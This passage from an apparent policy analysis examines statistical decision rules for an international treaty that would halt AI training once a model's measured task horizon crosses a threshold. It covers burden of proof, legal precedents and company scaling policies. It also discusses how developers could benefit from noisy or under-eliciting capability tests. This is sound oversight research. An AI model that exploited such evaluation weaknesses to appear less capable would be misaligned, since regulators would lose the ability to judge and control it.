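In the rows above H = T, the percentages are false alarm rates. In the H = T row and those below it, the rate of missed crossings is 100% minus the percentage shown. The lower-end rule misses the crossing 79% of the time for a model with a 12-hour horizon, and the upper-end rule gives a false alarm 87% of the time for a model with a six-hour horizon.

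The three columns show the same curve, shifted. When f is 2, a lower-end rule with a threshold of eight hours gives the same rulings as a best-estimate rule with a threshold of 16 hours or an upper-end rule with a threshold of 32. As long as f is constant, negotiators who argue about which end of the interval to use are in effect arguing about T. If f varies between models, changing T no longer makes the rules equivalent, so the choice of rule matters too. For a model whose interval extends a factor of 3.5 each way, the lower-end rule at eight hours is equivalent to a best-estimate rule at 28 hours.

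### From margin to months

If the longest task horizon doubles every D months, then t months after the crossing it is

$$H = T \times 2^{t/D}$$

A rule with margin m has an even chance of declaring a crossing when H = mT, which happens at t = D log₂ m. A margin of a factor of two therefore costs one doubling time. At the current 3.6 months, the running example gives these dates, measured from the true crossing:

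| Rule | 5% chance of declaring | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end | 6.6 months before | 3.6 months before | 0.6 months before |
| Best estimate | 3.0 months before | at the crossing | 3.0 months after |
| Lower end | 0.6 months after | 3.6 months after | 6.6 months after |

Wider intervals increase the delay between the upper-end and lower-end rules declaring a crossing. If the interval reaches a factor of 3.5 each way, the lower-end rule has a 50% chance of having declared a crossing by 6.5 months after the true one, and a 95% chance by 12 months, when the horizon is ten times the threshold. ErnestScribbler found that including the scatter in human times makes intervals 14% wider, which would delay the lower-end rule by another two weeks.

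Faster progress shortens these delays but doesn't make them safer, because the lower-end rule still has only an even chance of declaring the crossing when the true horizon is twice the limit the parties agreed to. At the 207-day doubling time of 2019 to early 2025, the horizon would reach that point almost seven months after the crossing, compared with 3.6 months now.

The dates also assume that the body can run a test at any moment, but in practice it can test only when a developer submits a model, so horizons move in steps. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. Suppose a new leading model arrives at that interval, each with a horizon 1.6 times the last, which matches the current pace. If the first model past the threshold has a horizon of 1.3T, the next two have horizons of about 2.1T and 3.4T. Under the lower-end rule, the three tests, taken separately, have an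 11%, 56% and 93% chance of leading to a declared crossing. Each miss delays the declaration by 2.5 months, in addition to the time the evaluation takes.

At the same pace, about three models would have horizons between half and twice the threshold, where the rules are most likely to disagree. A factory inspector makes few mistakes if the factory rarely produces items near the limit, but the horizons of successive frontier models have to pass through this range as they rise.

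The time between tests can be long. METR added no new models to its chart between 20 February and 10 April 2026, seven weeks in which the longest horizon would grow by more than a third at the current pace. METR also warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it is sometimes significant. No choice of margin can make up for missing tests, but an agreement could require developers to submit models at fixed intervals, including models they have not released.

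### Rulings on the published estimates

The next table applies the three rules to the estimates tabulated earlier, at thresholds of 8, 16 and 40 hours. Each cell lists the rules under which the estimate counts as crossing the threshold.

| Model | T = 8 hours | T = 16 hours | T = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | none | none | none |
| GPT-5 | upper end | none | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | upper end | upper end | none |
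| Claude Opus 4.5, second suite | upper end | none | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | best estimate, upper end | upper end | upper end |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | all three | best estimate, upper end | upper end; best estimate unclear |

The rules give different results in at least half of the 18 cells. In the last cell, the estimate is given only as "at least 16 hours," so it is unclear whether the best estimate would reach 40 hours.

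For an eight-hour threshold, the choice of rule would have shifted the date of a declared crossing by up to 20 weeks (4.6 months). Among the models in the table, Opus 4.5 would have been the first to meet the upper-end rule, when METR added it on 19 December 2025. Opus 4.6 would have been the first to meet the best-estimate rule, on 20 February 2026, and Mythos Preview the first to meet the lower-end rule, on 8 May. The running example implies a gap of 7.2 months, but horizons were growing faster than the current trend during that period.

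Two of the eight-hour results are very close. GPT-5's interval on the second suite ends at exactly 480 minutes, so the upper-end rule would give the opposite result if it ended one minute earlier. The lower end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, 6% above the threshold, so a drop of 10 to 15%, like the one METR (2026) got by capping task lengths, would reverse that result.

A body using the upper-end rule would have declared that Opus 4.5 had crossed the 16-hour threshold, because the upper end of its first-suite interval was 21 hours. When METR (2026) moved the model to the second suite in January 2026, the upper end fell to 12 hours. The body would then have had to withdraw its ruling, even though the best estimate had risen slightly.

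Deciding whether a model has passed 40 hours requires extrapolation, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If the log error is estimated from the upper end of its interval, Opus 4.6 has about an 8% chance of a true horizon of 40 hours or more, yet the upper-end rule would halt training. This threshold matters now because of newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about 40 hours by Faisal's account. If Astra's interval ran from 20 to 80 hours, a factor of two each way, the lower-end rule would put it past 16 hours but not past 40. The best-estimate rule could give either result at 40, because the estimate is so close to the threshold.

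### Lopsided intervals

The lower-end and upper-end rules are symmetric only when the interval extends by the same factor above and below the best estimate. For Opus 4.6, it extends down by a factor of 2.3 and up by a factor of 5.5. If every interval had that shape, the lower-end rule would declare a crossing at an estimate of 2.3 times T, and the upper-end rule at less than a fifth of T. The lower-end rule would then reach an even chance of declaring a crossing about four months late, and the upper-end rule about nine months early.

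Real intervals become more lopsided as models approach the limit of the suite, so the margin in an upper-end rule depends on how T compares with the longest tasks. With T at eight hours, GPT-5's estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes was just high enough to trigger the rule, a margin of 2.2. With T at 40 hours, Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was more than high enough, so the margin was at least 3.3. A shortage of long tasks can therefore trigger a halt by itself.

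The best-estimate rule doesn't use the interval, but lopsided errors still affect it. If repeated evaluations of a model scattered around its true horizon the way METR's resampled horizons for Opus 4.6 scatter around 12 hours, large overestimates would be more common than large underestimates. With an eight-hour threshold, the rule would then give a false alarm 37% of the time for a model whose true horizon is six hours, and would miss a 12-hour model 17% of the time.

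Under the same assumption, the lower-end rule would no longer limit false alarms to 2.5%. For a model just below the threshold, it gives a false alarm when the estimate is more than 2.3 times too high, which would happen about 17% of the time. But the upper tail may be long only because the suite distinguishes poorly between very strong models. In that case, a model with a true horizon near the threshold would have a shorter tail, and the 2.5% limit would hold. The published intervals support this explanation, because they become more lopsided as the estimates rise. The body could check it by counting how often the lower end exceeds the true value in the simulated results it uses to test its code.

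### A lower-end rule in routine use

From 1 January 2027, every EU country will have to use a lower-end rule when checking food for pesticides, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026). EU law sets a maximum residue level for each pesticide in each type of food. If a laboratory measures a concentration x with uncertainty U, the food breaks the limit only when

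$$x - U > \text{maximum residue level}$$

For almost all pesticides, U is 50% of x, so a food fails only if the measured concentration is more than twice the limit. This is the same margin as in the running example. In the regulation's illustration, the limit is 1 and the result is 2.2. Subtracting half of 2.2 leaves 1.1, which is over the limit, so the food fails. A result of 1.9 would pass. For copper, U is only 20% of x.

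The regulation makes existing practice binding. The current version of the European Commission's laboratory guidance, *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, has applied since January 2024. The European Food Safety Authority tells consumers in *Pesticide residues in food* that a result above the limit does not automatically make food non-compliant. In monitoring results reported by Food Safety Magazine, 2.4% of samples exceeded a limit, but 1.2% were still over it after laboratories allowed for uncertainty, so about half of the samples that would fail a best-estimate rule passed the lower-end rule.

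A treaty body could adopt the fixed margin. The European Commission requires every laboratory to use the same 50% margin, even if a laboratory's own method is more precise, so a ruling does not depend on which laboratory ran the test. A fixed factor of two for task horizons would give Opus 4.5 an upper end of 9 hours 38 minutes on the first suite and 10 hours 40 minutes on the second. With that factor, a body using the upper-end rule would not have made the 16-hour ruling that it had to withdraw. Opus 4.6 would have an upper end of 24 hours and would no longer count as past 40 hours.

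But the default applies only if each laboratory shows that its own uncertainty is no larger than 50%, and task-horizon estimates would often fail that condition. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends more than a factor of two above and below the estimate, so a fixed factor of two would understate the uncertainty. The Commission also based its figure on long-term comparisons between laboratories, which can reveal errors that one laboratory would repeat every time. For task horizons, the equivalent would be several organisations building their own suites, timing their own people and testing the same models.

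The regulation normally gives traders the benefit of the doubt, but it allows authorities to give them less when a residue is high enough that someone eating the food could exceed the safe short-term dose. Authorities may then subtract a smaller uncertainty, require less confidence, or both. Unlike a missed pesticide violation, a missed AI crossing becomes more serious over time because the task horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

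### The case for and against each rule

The upper-end rule is best at preventing missed crossings. If the intervals are accurate, any one test has at most a 2.5% chance of missing a crossing, and the risk falls quickly as H rises above T. The rule makes sense if the parties think that even a few months of training past the threshold could do irreversible harm. But it has an even chance of triggering a halt when the true horizon is only half the threshold. Developers would object, usually correctly, that they had kept within the agreed limit. The rule also gives parties who want a halt a reason to tolerate wide intervals.

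The best-estimate rule is the easiest to explain and gives the parties the least to argue about, because the ruling doesn't depend on how they resample the data or which errors they include in the interval. It also favours neither side when the estimate equals T. But it ignores how uncertain the estimate is. An estimate of nine hours crosses an eight-hour threshold whether the interval runs from 8.5 to 9.5 hours or from 3 to 60. A body that adopts this rule therefore needs a limit on the width of the interval, as in the legal metrology example, but published estimates are not yet precise enough to meet a strict limit.

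The lower-end rule produces the rulings that are hardest to dispute, which matters if a government has to stop a company from training a model worth billions of dollars. Its drawback is that it delays rulings, most of all when the suite is running out of hard tasks, which is also when models are strongest. The parties can offset the delay by agreeing on a lower threshold. Suppose they want an even chance of a halt when the true horizon reaches 16 hours, and the lower end is always half the best estimate. They can then set T at eight hours and use the lower-end rule, and each ruling would come with strong evidence that the model had passed the agreed threshold. This only works if the margin stays at a factor of two, so the parties would also have to keep adding long tasks as models improve.

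## Who has to prove what, and what happens when the test cannot tell

The lower-end and upper-end rules start from different null hypotheses, so they place the burden of proof on different parties. A null hypothesis is the claim that stands until the data refute it. If that claim is "this model has not crossed the threshold", the body must refute it before halting training. If it is "this model has crossed", the developer must refute it before training can continue.

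Each claim leads to one of the rules once the parties decide how often they will tolerate rejecting it wrongly. At the 2.5% tolerance that matches a 95% interval, the body can reject "not crossed" only when

$$\ln \hat{H} - \ln T \ge 1.96\,\sigma$$

which is the same as requiring the lower end of the interval to be at or above T. By the same reasoning, the developer refutes "crossed" only when ln Ĥ is more than 1.96σ below ln T, which puts the upper end below T. Any higher estimate leaves the claim of a crossing in place, as the upper-end rule does.

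### Burden and standard

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Negotiators can set the two separately. The table gives the lowest estimate that would lead to a halt under each combination, assuming an eight-hour threshold and an interval that runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

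| Certainty required | Body must prove a crossing | Developer must rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 h | 8 h |
| 75% | 10.2 h | 6.3 h |
| 90% | 12.6 h | 5.1 h |
| 97.5% | 16 h | 4 h |
| 99.99% | 29.8 h | 2.1 h |

At an eight-hour threshold, the burden of proof hardly matters with a 50% standard, because only an estimate of exactly eight hours would be inconclusive, but with a 97.5% standard it determines the ruling for every estimate between 4 and 16 hours. At this threshold, the burden would have determined the rulings on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

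The table also suggests a compromise in which developers accept the burden of proof in exchange for a lower standard. If they had to show only a 75% chance that they were below the threshold, the halt would come at an estimated horizon of 6.3 hours instead of 4.

### Developers that could not rule a threshold out

AI companies have had to assign the burden of proof in their safety policies, in which a capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to prevent theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a release with weaker protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. TechRepublic's *Anthropic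 Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model, but set no date for deciding.

This is an upper-end rule without numbers. Anthropic's policy once specified a sixfold buffer in model scaling between the tested model and the threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

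As models improved, ruling out a crossing became harder and more subjective, as Anthropic (2026) conceded in February 2026 when it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy that set this threshold. The July 2026 version has a higher threshold for automated research, which Anthropic will consider met if it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. An inconclusive assessment now leaves the threshold uncrossed.

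Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic has both concluded that a model crosses this threshold and heavily redacted its public risk report. If Anthropic missed a crossing, the policy would therefore not require a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one at other times.

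The same policy recommends that once a model crosses a threshold, its developer should make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. This puts the burden back on the developer, but Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. AiNews reports that Anthropic blamed the change on a "zone of ambiguity", in which its predefined thresholds did not provide the clear signals for industry-wide action that it had hoped for.

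OpenAI has also treated models that might have crossed a capability threshold as if they had. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called its foundation for managing severe risks, forbids deploying a model above certain thresholds until safeguards are sufficient. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

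On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Many of those workloads were still on hold 11 days later, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

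Both companies have at times accepted the burden of showing that a model was below a threshold. When they could not show this, each added safeguards and released its model. Under an international halt, a developer could not regain permission to train by adding safeguards, so it would have much more reason to contest the burden. The companies also decided for themselves whether they had met the burden, and did not state how much certainty they required.

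### Veerpalu v. FIS

The Court of Arbitration for Sport has already heard a challenge to a statistical margin in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*. Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, gave a blood sample in January 2011. A laboratory in Cologne reported that it contained synthetic growth hormone, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years.

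The human body also makes growth hormone, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold, so the test uses a ratio rather than a simple limit on the amount. Synthetic growth hormone has only one of the molecular forms that occur naturally in fairly stable proportions, so an injection raises that form's share. Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had set decision limits for men of 1.81 on the first kit and 1.68 on the second, and an athlete broke the rules only if his ratios exceeded both limits in both an A-sample and a B-sample. Veerpalu's ratios were 2.62 and 3.07 in the A-sample and 2.73 and 2.00 in the B-sample.

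WADA intended 99.99% of clean athletes to fall below the limits, a false positive rate of one in 10,000. It calculated the limits from a 2009 study of athletes. African athletes tended to have higher ratios than white athletes, so WADA analysed the groups separately and adopted the higher limits, which came from the African men. This protected clean athletes but made the limits depend on data from 45 men for one kit and 48 for the other.

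A sample of 45 is too small to estimate the frequency of a one-in-10,000 event directly, so WADA fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve, and extended it far beyond the data. Even if that distribution were exactly right, a limit set from a sample of that size could plausibly have a true false positive rate anywhere from about one in 500 to less than one in 300,000.

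Two later studies were supposed to confirm the limits. The first study added only 38 male samples for the second kit, one of them an extreme outlier, and the second study had 352. The lognormal distribution fitted badly in both studies. WADA switched to a gamma distribution, which has a thinner upper tail, and obtained limits no higher than the published ones.

The court's panel of three arbitrators divided the burden of proof by issue. FIS had to prove that the test and its limits were reliable, to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the panel presumed that an accredited laboratory had followed the rules. Veerpalu could overturn that presumption only by showing that the laboratory had departed from the rules and that this had more likely than not caused a false positive.

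He failed on the laboratory's work but won on the limits. The panel had three objections:

- It could not tell which samples WADA had excluded from the studies, or why.
- The samples were too small to locate the 99.99% point reliably, at least for the second kit.
- Witnesses for FIS had said that WADA used the lognormal distribution throughout, and FIS disclosed the switch only in December 2012, six months after the hearing. The panel believed that keeping the lognormal would have produced significantly higher limits.

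In March 2013 the panel overturned the ban. It wrote that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken growth hormone, and that new studies might well confirm the limits. FIS lost because it had the burden of proof and had not shown how WADA had arrived at those limits.

FasterSkier reported that the ruling effectively made it impossible to prosecute anyone else using the same limits. Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier, had an A-sample ratio about twice the limit on the first kit and two-thirds above the limit on the second. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka* recounts that a Finnish board cleared him in June 2013 because nobody had proved that the correct limits were lower than his results. WADA had commissioned a new study by that December, but a second Finnish board agreed with the first because other scientists had not yet had a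 chance to examine the study. WADA appealed and issued revised limits in June 2014.

### Defending a margin

A developer could challenge a treaty body's ruling in the same way. The developer might accept that task horizons are a sound measure and that the evaluators made no mistakes, but argue that nobody had shown that a margin of two keeps false alarms to 2.5%. Lallukka's case shows that the ruling might be overturned even if the estimate were far above the threshold.

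The body would be wise not to promise more certainty than its data can support. Of the 10,000 resampled horizons in METR's bootstrap, about 250 lie beyond the 97.5% point, but only one lies beyond the 99.99% point. A margin for 99.99% certainty would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail, as WADA's did.

The body should also record in writing why it discards any run or drops any task, as the panel recommended for samples in future doping studies. If it changes the curve it fits to the results, it must recalculate the margin under the new curve and publish both versions. Outside statisticians should review the calculation before the first ruling, because any later correction would look like an attempt to win the case.

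Even a careful body could lose a challenge to its margin. WADA took more than 14 months after the ruling to issue new limits, and at the current doubling time the longest task horizon would grow about 16-fold over that period. An agreement therefore needs a fallback, such as using the best-estimate rule until the body can justify a new margin. The parties would also have to decide whether a halt continues during a challenge. Lallukka, for example, was suspended for almost 20 months before the first Finnish board cleared him.

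The panel's division of the burden of proof would suit task horizons well. The body would have to prove that its suite, curve and margin are reliable. An accredited evaluator would then be presumed to have run a particular test properly. A developer that complained of a broken task would have to show that the fault had probably changed the ruling.

### Who gains from a noisy test

The burden of proof also affects how much each side wants a precise test. Under the lower-end rule, the developer gains from a noisy one. If a model's true horizon is 24 hours and the threshold is eight, the rule fails to trigger a halt 13% of the time when the interval extends a factor of two either side of the estimate, and 60% of the time when it extends a factor of 3.5.

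Under the upper-end rule, a developer whose model is safely below the threshold would have good reason to pay for more tasks and more human timings, because a narrower interval makes a halt less likely. A model with a true horizon of three hours triggers a halt 66% of the time when the interval extends a factor of 3.5 each way, 21% of the time with a factor of two, and less than 1% of the time with a factor of 1.5. The body would have to choose the tasks itself, because otherwise the developer could pay for ones that its models find hard.

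The developer's statistical arguments would also depend on the rule. Its lawyers would want the interval to include every possible source of error under the lower-end rule, from scatter in human times to the shape of the curve, but would call the same errors negligible under the upper-end rule.

Developers control much of what determines how good a test is, because they decide who gets access to an unreleased model, when, for how long, and to which version. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. Such restrictions can have ordinary reasons, but they limit the evidence either way. In August OpenAI planned to have government agencies and "select" safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a nearly unredacted risk report, which is far less than access to test the model. METR publishes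 an estimate only once a model is public, so a body that relied on published estimates would miss models that a company used only internally.

The evaluator controls access to the test tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder for a developer to check whether a task is fair. A treaty body could let independent experts inspect disputed tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

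Fixing the margin at a factor of two, as the EU does for pesticides, would weaken the incentive to make tests noisy. With an interval that reaches a factor of 3.5, the 24-hour model would then avoid being declared over the threshold 26% of the time instead of 60%. Some incentive would remain, because a noisier test is more likely to give a strong model a low estimate. The burden of proof could also depend on the developer's conduct. The body would normally have to prove a crossing, but a developer that refused the access required by the testing plan would have to rule one out.

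Neither remedy deals with tests that underestimate a model's abilities. A developer gains from a low estimate whoever bears the burden of proof, and the estimate can be low without any intent to deceive. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Evaluators therefore need enough time and computing power to find out the most a model can do.

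### Results beyond the suite's range

Even a cooperative developer and a competent evaluator sometimes cannot produce a usable estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so METR reported the horizon of Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

An off-scale result can prove that a model has crossed a lower threshold, as it did for Mythos Preview at eight hours, but it cannot show that a model is below a higher one, because no task in the suite is hard enough to reveal where the model starts to fail. If the developer has the burden of proof, every off-scale result therefore counts as a crossing, however high T is. If the body has the burden, an off-scale result never proves a crossing of a threshold above the suite's range. Parties who want neither outcome have to state that in the agreement.

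Suppose T is 40 hours. If a result of "at least 16 hours" counts as a crossing, the effective threshold is 16 hours, and the halt comes almost five months early at the current pace. This default gives developers a reason to help build longer tasks, but it gives parties who want a halt a reason to obstruct that work. At the extreme, a suite of ten-minute tasks would stop all frontier training. To limit this problem, the agreement could count an off-scale result as a crossing only if the suite measured reliably up to at least half of T. With T at 40 hours, METR's second suite would not qualify.

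Counting an inconclusive result as "not crossed" follows the principle that nobody should face a halt because a measurement failed. But it exempts the strongest models, since a model with a 200-hour horizon would get the same "at least 16 hours" result as one with a 20-hour horizon. The exemption would last until someone extended the test suite, and developers would have no reason to help.

The remaining default is to retest by a deadline with longer tasks. Timing people on such tasks is expensive but feasible. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks of about 40 hours would take 3,600 hours. All the human attempts in METR's original study took 2,529 hours. Thirty people could do the work in three weeks full-time, although writing the tasks and recruiting qualified people would take longer. With a 90-day deadline, the longest task horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8 before the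 ruling.

A deadline only postpones the choice between the other two defaults. The parties would still have to say whether training continues in the meantime, and what happens if the new result is also beyond the test's range or never arrives. If the developer caused the delay, it is easy to justify counting the model as having crossed the threshold. If the body failed to produce the tasks, counting the model as having crossed would punish the developer for someone else's failure, while counting it as not having crossed would release a model that nobody could measure. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in 25 days while keeping the model under tighter controls, but it had unlimited access to the model and did not need anyone else to agree.

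Retesting works best as a backup for a suite that already extends well past the threshold. With a twofold margin, the lower-end rule declares that an eight-hour threshold has been crossed only once the estimate reaches 16 hours, which is where METR's second suite stops being reliable. For a 40-hour threshold, the suite would have to be reliable up to at least 80 hours. METR's newer suite relies mostly on estimated human times, so a body that used it could replace an off-scale result with a disputed one.

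## How many false alarms and missed crossings to accept

Nobody chose the 2.5% tolerance behind the lower-end and upper-end rules with a halt to AI training in mind. Statisticians have two main ways to choose such a number. They can cap the rate of one kind of error and then make the other as rare as possible, or they can compare the harm each kind does.

### Capping the false alarm rate

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out how to choose a decision rule when the false alarm rate is capped. They looked for rules that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to establish whether any particular hypothesis was true. A treaty body using their method would first set α, the highest false alarm rate it could accept, and then pick the rule with the fewest missed crossings among those within that limit.

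To find that rule, the body asks how much better a longer horizon explains the estimate than a horizon of T does. For a longer horizon H₁, and an estimate with log error σ, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{\ln(H_1/T)}{\sigma^2}\left(\ln\hat{H}-\ln\sqrt{T H_1}\right)\right]$$

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule declares a crossing when this ratio is high enough. The ratio rises with Ĥ whatever H₁ is, so the best rule is simply a cutoff on the estimate, and the same cutoff is best against every longer horizon. False alarms are most likely for a model just below the threshold. To keep them at α even there, the body declares a crossing when

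$$\hat{H} \ge T e^{z\sigma}$$

where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability α. The table uses the running example, with a threshold of eight hours and an interval that reaches a factor of two each way.

| Cap on false alarms | Lowest estimate that counts | Chance of missing a 12-hour model | Chance of missing a 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2 h | 88% | 64% |
| 5% | 14.3 h | 69% | 38% |
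| 10% | 12.6 h | 55% | 25% |
| 20% | 10.8 h | 38% | 13% |
| 50% | 8 h | 13% | 2.5% |

The body could instead cap the rate of missed crossings. To miss a model exactly at the threshold no more than 10% of the time, it would have to declare a crossing whenever the estimate is 5.1 hours or more.

A standard use of the theory is in factories. Birnbaum (1977) gives the example of a lamp manufacturer that tests a sample from each batch before deciding whether to sell the batch. The manufacturer makes this decision repeatedly, so it can work out what a 5% error rate will cost over a year. A treaty body might rule on only a dozen models before it halts anything, though its false alarms would still accumulate from one test to the next. With so few rulings, a long-run rate is a weaker guide, and anyone who caps the error rate out of habit is judging which mistake is worse without saying so.

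### Weighing the two costs

The alternative is to state that judgement openly. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_missed the cost of a missed crossing, and p the probability, given the test result, that H is at or above T. If the body declares a crossing, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_false. If it does not, the expected cost is pC_missed. Declaring a crossing is the cheaper choice when

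$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{missed}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either mistake.

Calculating p requires a prior, which is a statement of how likely each horizon seemed before the test. The simplest is flat on the log scale, so that a horizon between 2 and 4 hours seemed as likely as one between 16 and 32. With this prior,

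$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\hat{H}/T)}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the body needs a probability above 50% that the threshold has been crossed before declaring it, which gives the best-estimate rule. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the required probability falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A standard normal variable has a 10% chance of falling below −1.28, so the cutoff is T × e^(−1.28 × 0.354), or about 0.64T. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, the required probability is 95% and the cutoff is about 1.8T.

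A 5% cap on false alarms gives the same cutoff. With a flat prior, a cap of α leads to the same decisions as treating a false alarm as (1 − α)/α times as bad as a missed crossing. Every rule discussed so far therefore implies how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed crossing, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Probability of a crossing needed | Implied judgement | Lowest estimate that counts |
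|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (upper-end rule) | A missed crossing is 39 times as costly | 0.5T |
| 10% | A missed crossing is 9 times as costly | 0.64T |
| 25% | A missed crossing is 3 times as costly | 0.79T |
| 50% (best-estimate rule) | The costs are equal | T |
| 95% | A false alarm is 19 times as costly | 1.8T |
| 97.5% (lower-end rule) | A false alarm is 39 times as costly | 2T |
| 99.99% (the doping standard in Veerpalu's case) | A false alarm is 9,999 times as costly | 3.7T |

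A mediator could ask each delegation to defend its ratio of needless halts to missed crossings. Among ten models that each have a 10% chance of having crossed, about nine would not have crossed, so a delegation that proposes a 10% cutoff is willing to accept nine needless halts to prevent one missed crossing. A delegation that proposes the lower-end rule would accept 39 missed crossings to prevent one needless halt, which is hard to defend for a threshold meant to mark a serious danger.

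The delegations may not have to agree on exactly how bad a missed crossing is relative to a false alarm. On METR's second suite, the probability of having crossed an eight-hour threshold was about 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for Opus 4.6, assuming a flat prior and taking the log error from whichever end of the interval is nearer the threshold. Halting at Opus 4.5 makes sense only if a missed crossing is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, and letting Opus 4.6 pass makes sense only if a false alarm is at least five times as bad as a missed crossing. Delegations anywhere between those positions would all have let Opus 4.5 pass and halted at Opus 4.6.

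The formula has a weakness, which is that missing a model with a horizon of 8.1 hours costs as much as missing one with a horizon of 30. Suppose instead that the cost of a mistake grows with the number of doublings between H and T. The body then declares a crossing when

$$C_{\text{missed}}\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\max\!\left(\ln\tfrac{H}{T},0\right)\right] > C_{\text{false}}\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\max\!\left(\ln\tfrac{T}{H},0\right)\right]$$

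where E is the average over the horizons that remain plausible after the test, and the two costs are now per doubling. At nine to one in favour of avoiding missed crossings, the cutoff rises from 0.64T to 0.74T. At 19 to one in favour of avoiding false alarms, it falls from 1.8T to 1.5T. Both move toward the threshold because a model with an estimate well below T has probably crossed only slightly if it has crossed at all, and a slight crossing now costs little. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar view of their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, under which they tolerated an occasional slight breach.

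### When the body already has an expectation

A flat prior ignores everything the body knew before the test. Suppose earlier models suggest that a new one should have a horizon of about six hours, give or take a factor of two. The test is equally uncertain, so the two sources deserve equal weight, and the body's new best guess is the geometric mean of six hours and the estimate. In general, if the expected horizon is H₀ and the log error of that expectation is τ, the cutoff is

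$$\hat{H} \ge T\left(\frac{T}{H_0}\right)^{\sigma^2/\tau^2} \exp\!\left(z\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\right)$$

where z is now the standard normal value for the required probability: −1.28 for 10%, 0 for 50% and 1.64 for 95%. For an eight-hour threshold, this gives:

| Relative costs | Flat prior | 6 hours expected | 12 hours expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crossing 9 times as costly | 5.1 h | 5.6 h | 2.8 h |
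| Equal | 8 h | 10.7 h | 5.3 h |
| False alarm 19 times as costly | 14.3 h | 24.3 h | 12.1 h |

The horizon expected before testing can affect the decision as much as the relative harm of false alarms and missed crossings. If the two errors are equally bad and the expected horizon is 12 hours, the body would halt training at an estimate of 5.3 hours. This is statistically sound, because a low result for a model that everyone expected to be strong is probably due to bad luck or poor testing. But the developer would have to stop even though its model tested well below the limit, and its lawyers would ask why a forecast should count against it.

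The parties would also fight over the forecast, because it would decide close rulings. A flat prior is also an assumption, and an odd one, because it treats a horizon of 100 to 200 hours as at least as likely as one of one to two hours. But nobody can adjust it to suit a particular model. If the parties want an informed prior, they should write its formula into the agreement before anyone knows which developer it will hurt.

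### What goes into each cost

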